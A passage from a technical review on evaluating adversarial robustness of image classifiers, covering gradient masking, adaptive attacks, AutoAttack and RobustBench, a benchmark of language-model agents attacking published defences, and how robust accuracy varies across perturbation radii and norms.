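These problems persist in newer applications. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences on images of web-shop pages like those AI agents read when acting for a user. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The samples were small, so the interval around the 40.0% is wide (28.3% to 51.7%), but it doesn't overlap with the interval for the informed attack.

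### Can a tester detect masking?

Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is a useful check. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so if a black-box attack does better in a test, the white-box attack was poor. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls such a result a strong indication of obfuscated gradients.

Croce and Hein's tables can be used to try the check. Square Attack is a black-box method that uses random search and the model's output scores instead of gradients. On 7 of the 28 CIFAR-10 models tested at a radius of about 8/255, it left lower accuracy than APGD with cross-entropy did. Zhang and Wang's model was one of the seven (59.12% against 64.42%). But the check can miss large errors. A model by Kim and Wang passed because its accuracy was higher under Square Attack (61.30%) than under APGD with cross-entropy (56.64%), yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy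 to 34.22%.

Defence papers often check a list of five common signs of obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have started to treat this list as a sufficient test. Some cases of obfuscation don't match the five signs, so a defence that shows none of them may still have useless gradients.

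### Adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence with full knowledge of how it works, have overturned many published claims. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen of them in a single 2020 paper on adaptive attacks. Brendel and colleagues list an MNIST defence called distillation, whose accuracy under attack fell from the 99.06% its designers claimed to 3.6% in an outside evaluation, and an ImageNet defence called logit pairing, whose accuracy fell from 27.9% to 0.6%.

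Designers can run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but they have little incentive to break them. Räber and colleagues describe a typical case in which a team broke a defence that used an image-generating model to clean up its inputs. The team then proposed an improved version, but tested it only against the attack that had broken the original.

Their own study made a more serious effort, but its results are still hard to interpret. They tested defences that compress and then reconstruct an image before classifying it, using several attacks designed for such defences. With JPEG, an ImageNet classifier had 0.24% accuracy at a radius of 8/255. Learned compression models that produce realistic reconstructions held up better. At the same radius, one scored 21.18% in its high-realism version and 8.60% in its low-realism version. The high-realism version's accuracy fell to 7.98% at 16/255.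 They attribute the difference between the versions to realism, not gradient masking. This may well be right, but the attacks used only 10 steps by default.

### AutoAttack

Expert attacks take time and are hard to standardise. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a stronger routine test that needs no tuning. It has four parts:

- APGD with cross-entropy loss, untargeted, with one run of 100 steps.
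- APGD with the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, with 100 steps for each.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, aimed at the same number of classes.
- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. Using different attacks matters because three of them fail badly on at least one model. APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best attack on the same model, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable, always less than 12 points behind the best.

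Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, with the same settings throughout, on more than 50 models from 35 recent papers, most of them published at leading conferences. For 13 of the 49 models without randomness, accuracy under attack was more than 10 points below the published figure, and for eight it was more than 30 points below. Six of the 13 had accuracy of about 1% or less.

AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues proposed a defence that made the classifier's output discontinuous, so gradients were of little help to an attacker. They reported 52.4% accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

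Sometimes the remaining uncertainty is small. The best MNIST model tested scored 93.96% under AutoAttack and had a certified lower bound of 93.32%. Its true robust accuracy lies between the two, so no future attack within that perturbation set can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.64 percentage points.

### Do PGD and AutoAttack rank defences alike?

Defenders of PGD-50 can reply that it still ranks ordinary adversarially trained models correctly if it overstates each one's robustness by about the same amount, and that it takes much less computation than stronger attacks.

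Croce and Hein's tables partly support this. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models they list at a radius of 8/255, the ten most accurate under AutoAttack rank in the same order under PGD with steps of ε/4 and cross-entropy loss. PGD overstates their accuracy by 0.8 to 4.7 points relative to AutoAttack. Rankings of models with similar accuracy are less reliable. The model from *Fast is better than free* is 1.1 points more accurate than the one from Mądry's group under PGD, but 0.8 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

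Across all 25 models, however, the PGD ranking is badly wrong at the top. The table shows the top five models under PGD and the model from Mądry's group. Pang and colleagues built the model with 0.00%, and Carmon and colleagues built the one that ranks first under AutoAttack.

| Designers | PGD accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Rank under PGD | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 85.73% | 0.00% | 1 | 25 |
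| Zhang and Xu | 71.42% | 36.45% | 2 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang (second model) | 69.10% | 26.93% | 3 | 22 |
| Zhang and Wang | 66.79% | 36.64% | 4 | 16 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.86% | 59.53% | 5 | 1 |
| Mądry's group | 44.83% | 44.04% | 20 | 10 |

Ranking the models by PGD accuracy would have put four of them above the most robust one, and one of those four had no robustness at all. Trusting PGD only for "ordinary" adversarial training doesn't help much, because it is hard to tell in advance which methods are ordinary. Zhang and Wang call their method "feature scattering-based adversarial training", Wang and Zhang call theirs "bilateral adversarial training", and Zhang and Xu call theirs "adversarial interpolation training". A reader can't tell from these names that PGD will overstate robustness by 30 points or more. The tester finds out by running a different attack, after which the PGD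 figure is of little use.

### Current benchmarks

*RobustBench*, the public ranking introduced earlier, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 adversarially trained models on the ranking's four main lists, 98 of them on the list for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞. MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 leads that list, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The best figure in Croce and Hein's 2020 table was 59.53%, so the measured gain is almost 16 points. The newest of the 98 models date from 2024.

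Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ranked attacks in *AttackBench*. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks in 815 experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each attack by how close it came, across all radii, to the best result from all the attacks combined. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the two versions of APGD scored 97.6% and 97.5%, while the one-step FGSM scored 62.9%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and none reached 100%, which supports combining several attacks.

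The same attack could also perform very differently in different software libraries. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, so it reached its computation limit before it had tried smaller perturbations. More restarts help when computation is unlimited, but they can weaken an attack that has a fixed limit. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, two versions of APGD scored 97% and 39.1%, and Cinà and colleagues point to a difference in the default loss. They also found five programming errors in published attack code. A paper that reports a PGD-50 result should therefore name the library it used.

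The main practical objection to AutoAttack is its computing time, which recent work has reduced. In April 2026 Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, used a single untargeted run that starts with cross-entropy loss and then switches to DLR. A further refinement steers the first few steps away from an unpromising class. On one CIFAR-10 model this attack left 67.44% accuracy after 275 seconds, while targeted APGD left 67.29% after 1,938 seconds. An untargeted run with cross-entropy alone took about as long as the new attack and left 70.28%. The faster attack makes it harder to justify plain PGD by its speed, at least for adversarially trained models. The paper didn't test defences that mask their gradients, which are the most likely to make a single attack overstate robustness.

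### Can AI agents do the testing?

An adaptive attack normally needs an expert to read the defence's code and work out where its gradients fail. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language-model agent can do this unaided. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers, and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must produce altered images within the stated limits. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its value on unaltered images.

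To assemble the collection, the team selected 211 papers with public code but could reproduce only 46 of them, mostly because software was outdated or instructions were missing. Researchers can't easily run a new attack on a defence whose code no longer works, so many published accuracy figures may never be checked with a stronger test.

In the March 2025 version, the best agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, obtained usable gradients for 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and succeeded against 11. Gradient masking caused much of the difficulty, because the agent never found the right fix when a defence's gradient was no use for an attack. Old software was another obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow.

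Results improved within months. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and several agents together broke 37%. Together, the agents broke 87% of the simplified versions, so untidy research code caused much of the remaining difficulty. These models are now more than a year old, so their scores are best read as a lower bound on what agents can do. Even in the March version, an attempt on one defence cost only $0.51 to $3.74. At that price, a designer who reports only PGD-50 can no longer argue that an adaptive attack would have taken too much work.

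## What do attacks at several radii add?

Running the same attack at several radii shows how quickly a model's accuracy falls as the allowed perturbation grows. It can also expose a failed attack, because some patterns of results are impossible when the attack works.

### Nested balls

True robust accuracy can't rise with the radius, because each larger ℓ∞ ball contains the smaller ones, as the ball of radius 8/255 contains the ball of radius 4/255. At radius zero, robust accuracy equals the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

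For a model trained at 8/255, a test at 4/255 uses only perturbations that were allowed in training. If the model's robust accuracy is 50% at 8/255, it is at least 50% at 4/255, whatever attack the tester runs. Results at smaller radii are worth reporting for readers who expect a weaker attacker, but they aren't evidence that robustness carries over to new attacks. A radius above 8/255 allows perturbations larger than any used in training, so it tests whether robustness extends past the training limit.

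Nesting also provides a check on the attack. If PGD leaves a model with 52% accuracy at 8/255 and 55% at 16/255, it fooled the model on 48% of the images at the smaller radius but only 45% at the larger. At least 3% of the images therefore have an adversarial example within 8/255, and so within 16/255, that the run at 16/255 missed. A tester can remove the inconsistency by counting every success at one radius as a success at all larger ones. This gives tighter upper bounds on robust accuracy but hides the evidence that the attack missed examples, so the paper should report the raw figures too.

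This check can reveal a weak attack but can't rule one out. A weak attack usually also succeeds more often at larger radii, so it can produce an accuracy curve that falls smoothly but is too high at every radius.

### The grey-image check

No classifier can stay accurate at a large enough radius. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the attacker can turn every test image into the same grey square. The classifier gives that square one label, so it can be correct only on images whose true label is the same. The largest class in the MNIST test set is the digit 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 11.35% at this radius. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size, the limit is 10%.

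Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper by Shaham and colleagues, who had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7 but had tested their models only with the one-step FGSM attack.

In a later case, the researchers caught the problem in their own results. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, trained an MNIST model at a radius of 0.5. It scored 80% at that radius under the same PGD settings as in training, which they say "obviously should not be possible". With 1,000 smaller steps, its accuracy fell to 30%. With 2,000 steps that followed the gradient itself instead of its sign, accuracy was between 14% and 20%. Even these figures are above 11.35%, the highest robust accuracy possible at this radius, so the strongest attack still missed adversarial examples that a tester could have found with a single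 plain grey image.

Shaeiri and colleagues attribute the 80% to gradient masking. A new model they trained against a finer version of PGD was only 30% accurate under that attack, and they believe that training at 0.5 would fail altogether if the search were accurate enough. They also report that their MNIST models passed tests with black-box, gradient-free and brute-force attacks, so the usual sanity checks don't replace this one.

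The grey-image bound disappears just below 0.5, and the change can be very sudden. Shaeiri and colleagues prove this for a simplified dataset with two classes in which every pixel is either 0 or 1. At any radius below 0.5, the best possible robust accuracy equals the best possible accuracy on unaltered images, because the attacker can't push a pixel past the midpoint and a classifier can undo the attack by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. At 0.5, the best possible robust accuracy drops to 50%, no better than guessing. MNIST is close to this case because most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. High accuracy at 0.4 is therefore mathematically possible on MNIST, and a tester can't dismiss it as an obvious error.

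### Beyond the training radius

Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at a range of radii. Below the training radius, accuracy was the same as or higher than at that radius, as it should be, because the larger radius allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just past the training radius of 0.3.

Shaeiri and colleagues report that a similar MNIST model scored 91% at 0.3 and 15% at 0.4. When they took a model trained at 0.3 and continued its training at 0.4, it scored 94% at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4. The stronger attacks that had revealed the 0.5 model's weakness did not significantly change these scores. The first model's sharp drop past 0.3 therefore comes from how it learned, since accuracy on MNIST can fall much less over the same range.

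Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, found the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The test attack was PGD with 20 steps and three restarts.

| Training | Unaltered images | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacks at 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Attacks at 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

A test at 0.1 alone would have shown two models of nearly equal robustness, but at 0.2 they differ by 60 points. Durgule also recorded the loss at every step of the attacks at 0.1. The averages ended at 0.39 and 0.44, so there was little sign of the gap in the average loss. The models differed more clearly in the number of steps the attack needed to fool them. Durgule concludes that robustness is highly specific to the radius, but the table supports this only for tests at a larger radius than the one used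 in training. The model trained at 0.2 was slightly better at 0.1 than the model trained at 0.1. The study used one small network and one easy dataset, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other models.

On CIFAR-10, training at a larger radius has a much greater downside. Shaeiri and colleagues used 200-step PGD to compare a model trained at 8/255 with two models whose training continued at a larger radius.

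| Training radius | Unaltered images | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Each model comes first in at least one column of this table. If a paper reported only the last column, the top model would be one that mislabels two-thirds of unaltered pictures. That model also has the flattest of the three curves, because it has little accuracy to lose, so a slow decline isn't a merit in itself.

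### When the radius belongs to another kind of attack

The choice of radii matters even more when a test involves several kinds of attack, because 8 units of one may do far more damage than 8 units of another. To study how robustness transfers, Kang and colleagues used five types of attack: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic warping, and one that alters the numbers JPEG compression uses to store an image. Each type had six or seven radii, each double the one before, for a total of 32 attacks. They trained models on 100 classes of ImageNet against each type at various radii, then ran all 32 attacks on every model.

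Training against large warps, with a radius of 4 or more, generally raised accuracy against warps of that size, but it lowered accuracy against all the other attacks. Kang and colleagues point out that testing at a single radius could not have revealed this. If a model resists one warp and fails against one ℓ∞ attack, the ℓ∞ attack may be stronger. But a difference in strength can't explain why extra training on warps lowers accuracy across the whole range of ℓ∞ radii.

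They also show how a bad choice of radii can mislead, by deliberately leaving out the small radii for ℓ1, warping and JPEG, and the large radii for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. In the remaining results, ℓ1 looked like a stronger attack than ℓ∞, ℓ2 or JPEG, and training against other attacks seemed to give almost no protection from warping. The full results show that such training did protect models from weak warps, which the biased selection had left out.

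Leaving out the large radii causes the opposite error and makes the defence look stronger than it is. In the study that introduced the fog and snow attacks, Kang and colleagues tested a model trained against ℓ2 attacks with a radius of 9,600 on the 0-to-255 scale. (An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 values, so this allows a root-mean-square change of about 25 per value.) The model seemed to defend well against small warps, but tests with larger ones showed that its robustness to ℓ2 attacks didn't transfer to warping. A paper that tested only small warps could have reported success against an unseen attack. The benchmark in that study therefore calibrates the range of radii for each attack.

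### Rankings that depend on the radius

Dong and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group with a TRADES model, both trained at 8/255. TRADES was more accurate under white-box attacks at a radius of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). They found that which of two models was more accurate could also change with the number of attack steps, and they advise researchers to publish curves of accuracy against both radius and attack strength.

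A reader who cares only about attacks within 8/255 can ignore a reversal at 38/255. At 8/255 the TRADES model was ahead, 56.8% to 48.3%, under an iterative attack much like PGD. The reversal matters when a paper calls one defence more robust than another without naming a radius.

Scionis and colleagues measured how often models' rankings change with radius by running AutoAttack at ten radii on 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places across these radii, and in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two. These counts probably exaggerate the problem a little, because only four of the CIFAR-10 models had trained on ℓ2 attacks alone, and a small difference in accuracy can move a model several places when others have similar accuracy. Even so, a leaderboard with a single radius can't show which gaps between models would remain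 at another radius.

### The whole curve at once

PGD needs a new run for every radius. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model err on each image, so a single run covers every radius. If dᵢ is the size of the smallest successful perturbation found for image i, then

accuracy at radius ε = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ 1 if dᵢ > ε, otherwise 0 ]

Suppose the smallest perturbations with which the attack fools a model on five images are 3, 6, 7, 10 and 20, in units of 1/255. At a radius of 4/255, the model still classifies four of the five images correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. Its accuracy falls to 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255. An image that the model misclassifies before any attack counts as a perturbation of zero.

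Dong and colleagues describe a way to get the same kind of curve from a fixed-radius attack. For each image, the tester searches for the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds by halving the remaining range after each attempt. This assumes that an attack that fails at one radius would also fail at every smaller one. If no adversarial example exists within a given radius, none exists within a smaller one, but an unreliable attack may still fail at the larger radius and succeed at the smaller.

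Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD, the AutoAttack attack with an adjustable step size, to change the radius as it runs. Their version starts with a radius based on a rough estimate of the distance to the model's decision boundary. Whenever the attack fools the model, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation found so far. Otherwise, it lets the radius grow. The step size changes in proportion to the radius.

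A minimum-norm attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example but can't underestimate it, so the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every radius. The curve also can't rise as the radius grows, because each image stops counting as robust at the distance the attack found for it. The earlier check for failed attacks therefore doesn't work here, since a poor minimum-norm attack makes the curve too high without making it rise.

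Scionis and colleagues address this weakness by combining several minimum-norm attacks and keeping the shortest distance for each image. They chose the combination on 17 models and tested it on 13 others, with a limit of 12,000 queries (forward and backward passes) per image. They scored each attack by comparing the area under its curve with the area obtained by running every attack in their collection. The combination equalled or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack was at some disadvantage because they had to estimate its curve by drawing straight lines between its results at ten radii.

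For ℓ∞ attacks at the single radius that *RobustBench* uses for each dataset, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average, and the new combination matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models. The minimum-norm approach therefore gives a whole curve of robust accuracy against radius with almost no loss of accuracy at the standard radius. AutoAttack can use up to 7,566 queries per image at one radius. The main weakness of the new combination is that all its attacks follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients.

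They also propose a way to rank defences without choosing a radius. For every image, they take the longest distance any model in the pool achieves, which gives the curve of an imaginary best model. A defence's score is the area under its curve as a percentage of the area under the best model's curve. Two examples, named after the models' designers, show how much the score can differ from accuracy at the standard radius.

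| Model | Dataset and norm | Accuracy at standard radius | Whole-curve score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 70.3% | 59.5 |
| Maini and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 58.9% | 60.4 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 46.1% | 65.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 45.3% | 74.1 |

The model by Wang and colleagues is 11 points ahead of the model by Maini and colleagues at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but it falls behind at larger radii and is slightly behind overall. The two ImageNet models are almost level at 4/255 but 8 points apart on the whole curve.

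The score still depends on a judgement about radii. An area gives equal weight to every radius up to the one at which the imaginary best model fails on its last image, and that radius may be far larger than in any attack a user expects. Adding a stronger model to the pool also changes the score. A published curve is more useful than any single summary number because readers can choose the range of radii that matters to them.

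Curves can also save computation. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new defence's curve. This is a sensible rule for screening, but it doesn't prove that the established model is better, because that model's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it.

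### How large a radius still makes sense?

All these curves depend on the assumption that the true label stays the same within the radius. The grey square is an extreme case in which it doesn't. At much smaller radii, an attacker can already turn one recognisable object into another. A model that keeps its original answer is then wrong, but standard robust accuracy counts that answer as correct.

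In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether changing MNIST images within a given radius could make people see a different digit. For each image, their algorithm found the most similar image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the radius allowed. They also made some images by hand. People then labelled the results, and an attempt counted as a success if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

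| ℓ∞ radius | Label changed by the algorithm | Label changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

If about a quarter of the digits can be changed into other digits within the usual MNIST radius of 0.3, a classifier that always agreed with people could have a robust accuracy of at most about 75%, because the standard measure counts any departure from the original label as an error. Yet the best MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests has a certified accuracy of 93.32%, so it must keep the original label on roughly a fifth of the images even when people would see a new digit. These rates come from a small sample of about 100 images, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

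At 0.4 the conflict is much worse. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model that was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any perturbation within 0.4. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images that the algorithm had altered, but on only 12% of those altered by hand, which is no better than guessing. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the model's answer stays the same even when the perturbation changes what people see. The 90% that Shaeiri and colleagues reported at 0.4 has the same problem, even if no attack can lower it.

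The rounding argument helps explain how a model can be highly robust and still badly wrong. An attacker with a radius of 0.4 can turn one digit into another by adding a grey stroke to a black background. A person sees the stroke clearly, but a classifier that rounds 0.4 down to 0 erases it.

A smaller radius avoids this error but allows the opposite one, since many larger changes leave the label alone. Tramèr and colleagues show that an ℓ2 perturbation of 19 can replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise. They also prove that building a measure of distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a measure, a program could classify any picture perfectly by copying the label of its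 nearest labelled neighbour.

CIFAR-10 has the same problem at its standard radius of 8/255, though to a lesser degree. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a model that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, then showed people the altered images that had fooled it. From this small study they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of AutoAttack's images, so people would score about 90%. They also fitted formulas to many training runs to predict how accuracy grows with model size and data. The predicted accuracy also levels off near 90%, though this is a long extrapolation. By the same extrapolation, reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

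The 90% is best read as an upper bound on human accuracy. AutoAttack searches for changes that fool a network, and a search for changes that fool people might alter the labels they give to more images, as the handmade MNIST digits did. Bartoldson and colleagues summarise earlier studies that support this. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that images made to fool ordinary networks also fooled people only when they had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small ℓ2 perturbations could mislead people on high-resolution ImageNet pictures, especially when the attacker built them against a network trained to be robust. An attack on a robust model is therefore more likely to change what the picture shows, so this problem grows as models become more robust.

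Any perturbation that changes the true label and fits within 8/255 also fits within 16/255, so the best score a correct classifier could achieve falls as the radius grows. On a curve that extends to 16/255 or 32/255, a high score at the largest radius may partly come from the model keeping the original label after the true label has changed. A tester can roughly estimate how much by asking people to label a sample of the attacked images at that radius.

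## What do attacks in other norms add?

A test in another norm can reveal weaknesses that tests in the training norm miss, because the attacker can spread or concentrate the changes differently. However, the training norm usually already allows some of the same changes, and an attack that works well in that norm may work badly in another.

### How far the balls overlap

Suppose a CIFAR-10 model is trained in ℓ∞ at a radius of 8/255 and tested in ℓ2 at 0.5. As the first section explained, the two balls overlap, but neither contains the other. An ℓ2 attacker who spreads the budget evenly over all 3,072 values changes each one by only 2.3/255, which is well inside the training ball. To leave that ball, the attacker has to concentrate the budget enough to change at least one value by more than 8/255.

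The same applies in ℓ1, where a common radius is 12.

| Test | Change per value if spread over all 3,072 | Fewest values for an even spread to stay within 8/255 | Most concentrated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 255 | one value, by half the range |
| ℓ1, radius 12 | 1.0/255 | 383 | 12 values, by the whole range |

Training therefore already covers some of the perturbations that an attack in a new norm can use. This overlap doesn't guarantee much, because the ℓ2 ball fits entirely inside the ℓ∞ training ball only if its radius is at most 8/255 (about 0.031), a sixteenth of the usual test radius.

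Robustness often carries over from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 at these radii, but much less to ℓ1. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter trained a CIFAR-10 model against ℓ∞ attacks at radius 0.03, just under 8/255. Its accuracy under attack was 50.7% in ℓ∞, 57.3% in ℓ2 at radius 0.5 and 16.0% in ℓ1 at radius 12. A model trained on ℓ2 attacks scored 61.6% on the same ℓ2 test, 4.3 points more. The ℓ2 attack was an easier test for the ℓ∞ model than the attack used in training, even though a paper could truthfully call it unseen.

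*Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness tests, reports a similar weakness in ten models from *RobustBench*. The ℓ∞-trained models were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks. Worst-case accuracy across norms was on average 23.5 points lower than accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks alone.

### The linear case

The difference between norms can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier gives an image x one label when the score w·x + b is positive and another when it is negative, and that a correctly classified image has a score of 1. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker has to lower the score by 1 to reach the decision boundary. The most effective perturbation of size ε depends on the norm used to measure it.

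- In ℓ∞, every value can move by ε at once, so the attacker moves each one against the sign of its weight. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁.
- In ℓ2, the best direction is directly opposite to w, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The score falls by ε‖w‖₂.
- In ℓ1, a unit of change costs the same wherever it goes, so the attacker spends it all on the value with the largest weight. The score falls by ε‖w‖∞.

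When an attacker is limited in ℓp, the weights are measured in the dual norm, ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The critical radius, the smallest at which an attack can succeed, is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. Two classifiers with four inputs each illustrate the consequences.

| Weights | Critical ℓ∞ radius | Critical ℓ2 radius | Critical ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 |
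| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

No ℓ∞ test can separate these classifiers on this image at any radius, but an ℓ2 test at radius 0.3 can, because it breaks only the classifier that relies on a single value.

Critical radii in different norms can differ more as the number of input dimensions grows. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images with a critical ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 could have a critical ℓ2 radius anywhere from 0.031 to 1.74 and a critical ℓ1 radius anywhere from 0.031 to 96. Many neural networks are close to linear near an image, so the calculation is a reasonable guide for small perturbations.

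### Why ℓ1 attacks need their own step

PGD normally takes the step that raises the loss fastest for a given step length. In ℓ1, that step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, just as the attack on a linear model changes only the input with the largest weight. Fifty steps starting from the original image therefore change at most 50 of its 3,072 values. A step has no effect if the chosen value is already at 0 or 1 and the gradient points outside the valid range.

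*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduces the Sparse ℓ1 Descent (SLIDE) attack to fix both problems. SLIDE changes every value whose gradient is above a chosen percentile in absolute value, all by equal amounts, and skips any value that can't move further in the required direction. For a gradient of (5, −4, 1, 0.5) and a total step of 1, ordinary ℓ1 PGD moves by (+1, 0, 0, 0), while SLIDE with a cut-off at the median moves by (+0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). With a cut-off at the 99th percentile, SLIDE changes about 31 values of a CIFAR-10 image at each step.

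The projection also differs between norms. In ℓ∞ the attack clips each value separately, and in ℓ2 it scales down the whole perturbation. To reach the nearest point in an ℓ1 ball, it shrinks every change by the same amount, stopping at zero. For example, the absolute values in the perturbation (5, −3, 1) add up to 9. If the radius is 6, each change shrinks by 1 and the result is (4, −2, 0). Scaling would also bring the total to 6, but it would move the perturbation further than necessary.

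SLIDE, an ℓ1 attack, was nearly as effective as EAD, a slower optimisation attack. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy was 19.4% under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when an image counted as a failure if any of three ℓ1 attacks succeeded, so even a well-designed ℓ1 attack missed some adversarial examples.

The percentile also matters in training. According to the full version of *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, models trained with a constant percentile overfitted to it and weren't robust in general. Tramèr and Boneh had to draw a new percentile between 80% and 99.5% at random for each attack and increase the number of steps from 10 to 20. A model that Maini and colleagues trained on ℓ1 PGD had a similar problem. It resisted that attack reasonably well, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% when they added ℓ1 attacks that don't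 use gradients.

### The MNIST model that seemed robust in ℓ2

A failed attack in a new norm looks the same as robustness that has carried over. The best-known case is the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues trained in ℓ∞ at a radius of 0.3. In an early version of their paper, they reported, based on PGD attacks, that it also had "significant resistance" to ℓ2 perturbations, with quite good accuracy even at a radius of 4.5. They remarked that changes this large could confuse even a human, which should have cast doubt on the result.

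In a later version, they dropped this claim. They wrote that the model was unlikely to be that robust, because such perturbations would change the true label, and that PGD had overestimated its ℓ2 robustness.

Other researchers had found the weakness by then. Within months of the first version, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped the limit of 0.3 per pixel and attacked the model with EAD in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. They found adversarial examples that changed some pixels a lot but had little visible distortion overall.

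In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) measured how much PGD had overestimated the model's ℓ2 robustness. At a radius of 1.5, the model's accuracy was 88% under PGD but 37% under the Boundary Attack. This attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the prediction wrong. The smallest perturbation it found for each image had a median size of 1.4, while the earlier PGD results had implied a median above 5.

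Only a little of the model's robustness carried over to other norms. Under all the ℓ2 attacks combined, at a radius of 1.5, it kept 35% accuracy, compared with 8% for an ordinary network. When the attacker could change any 12 pixels by any amount, the model's accuracy fell to 0%, while the ordinary network kept 19%.

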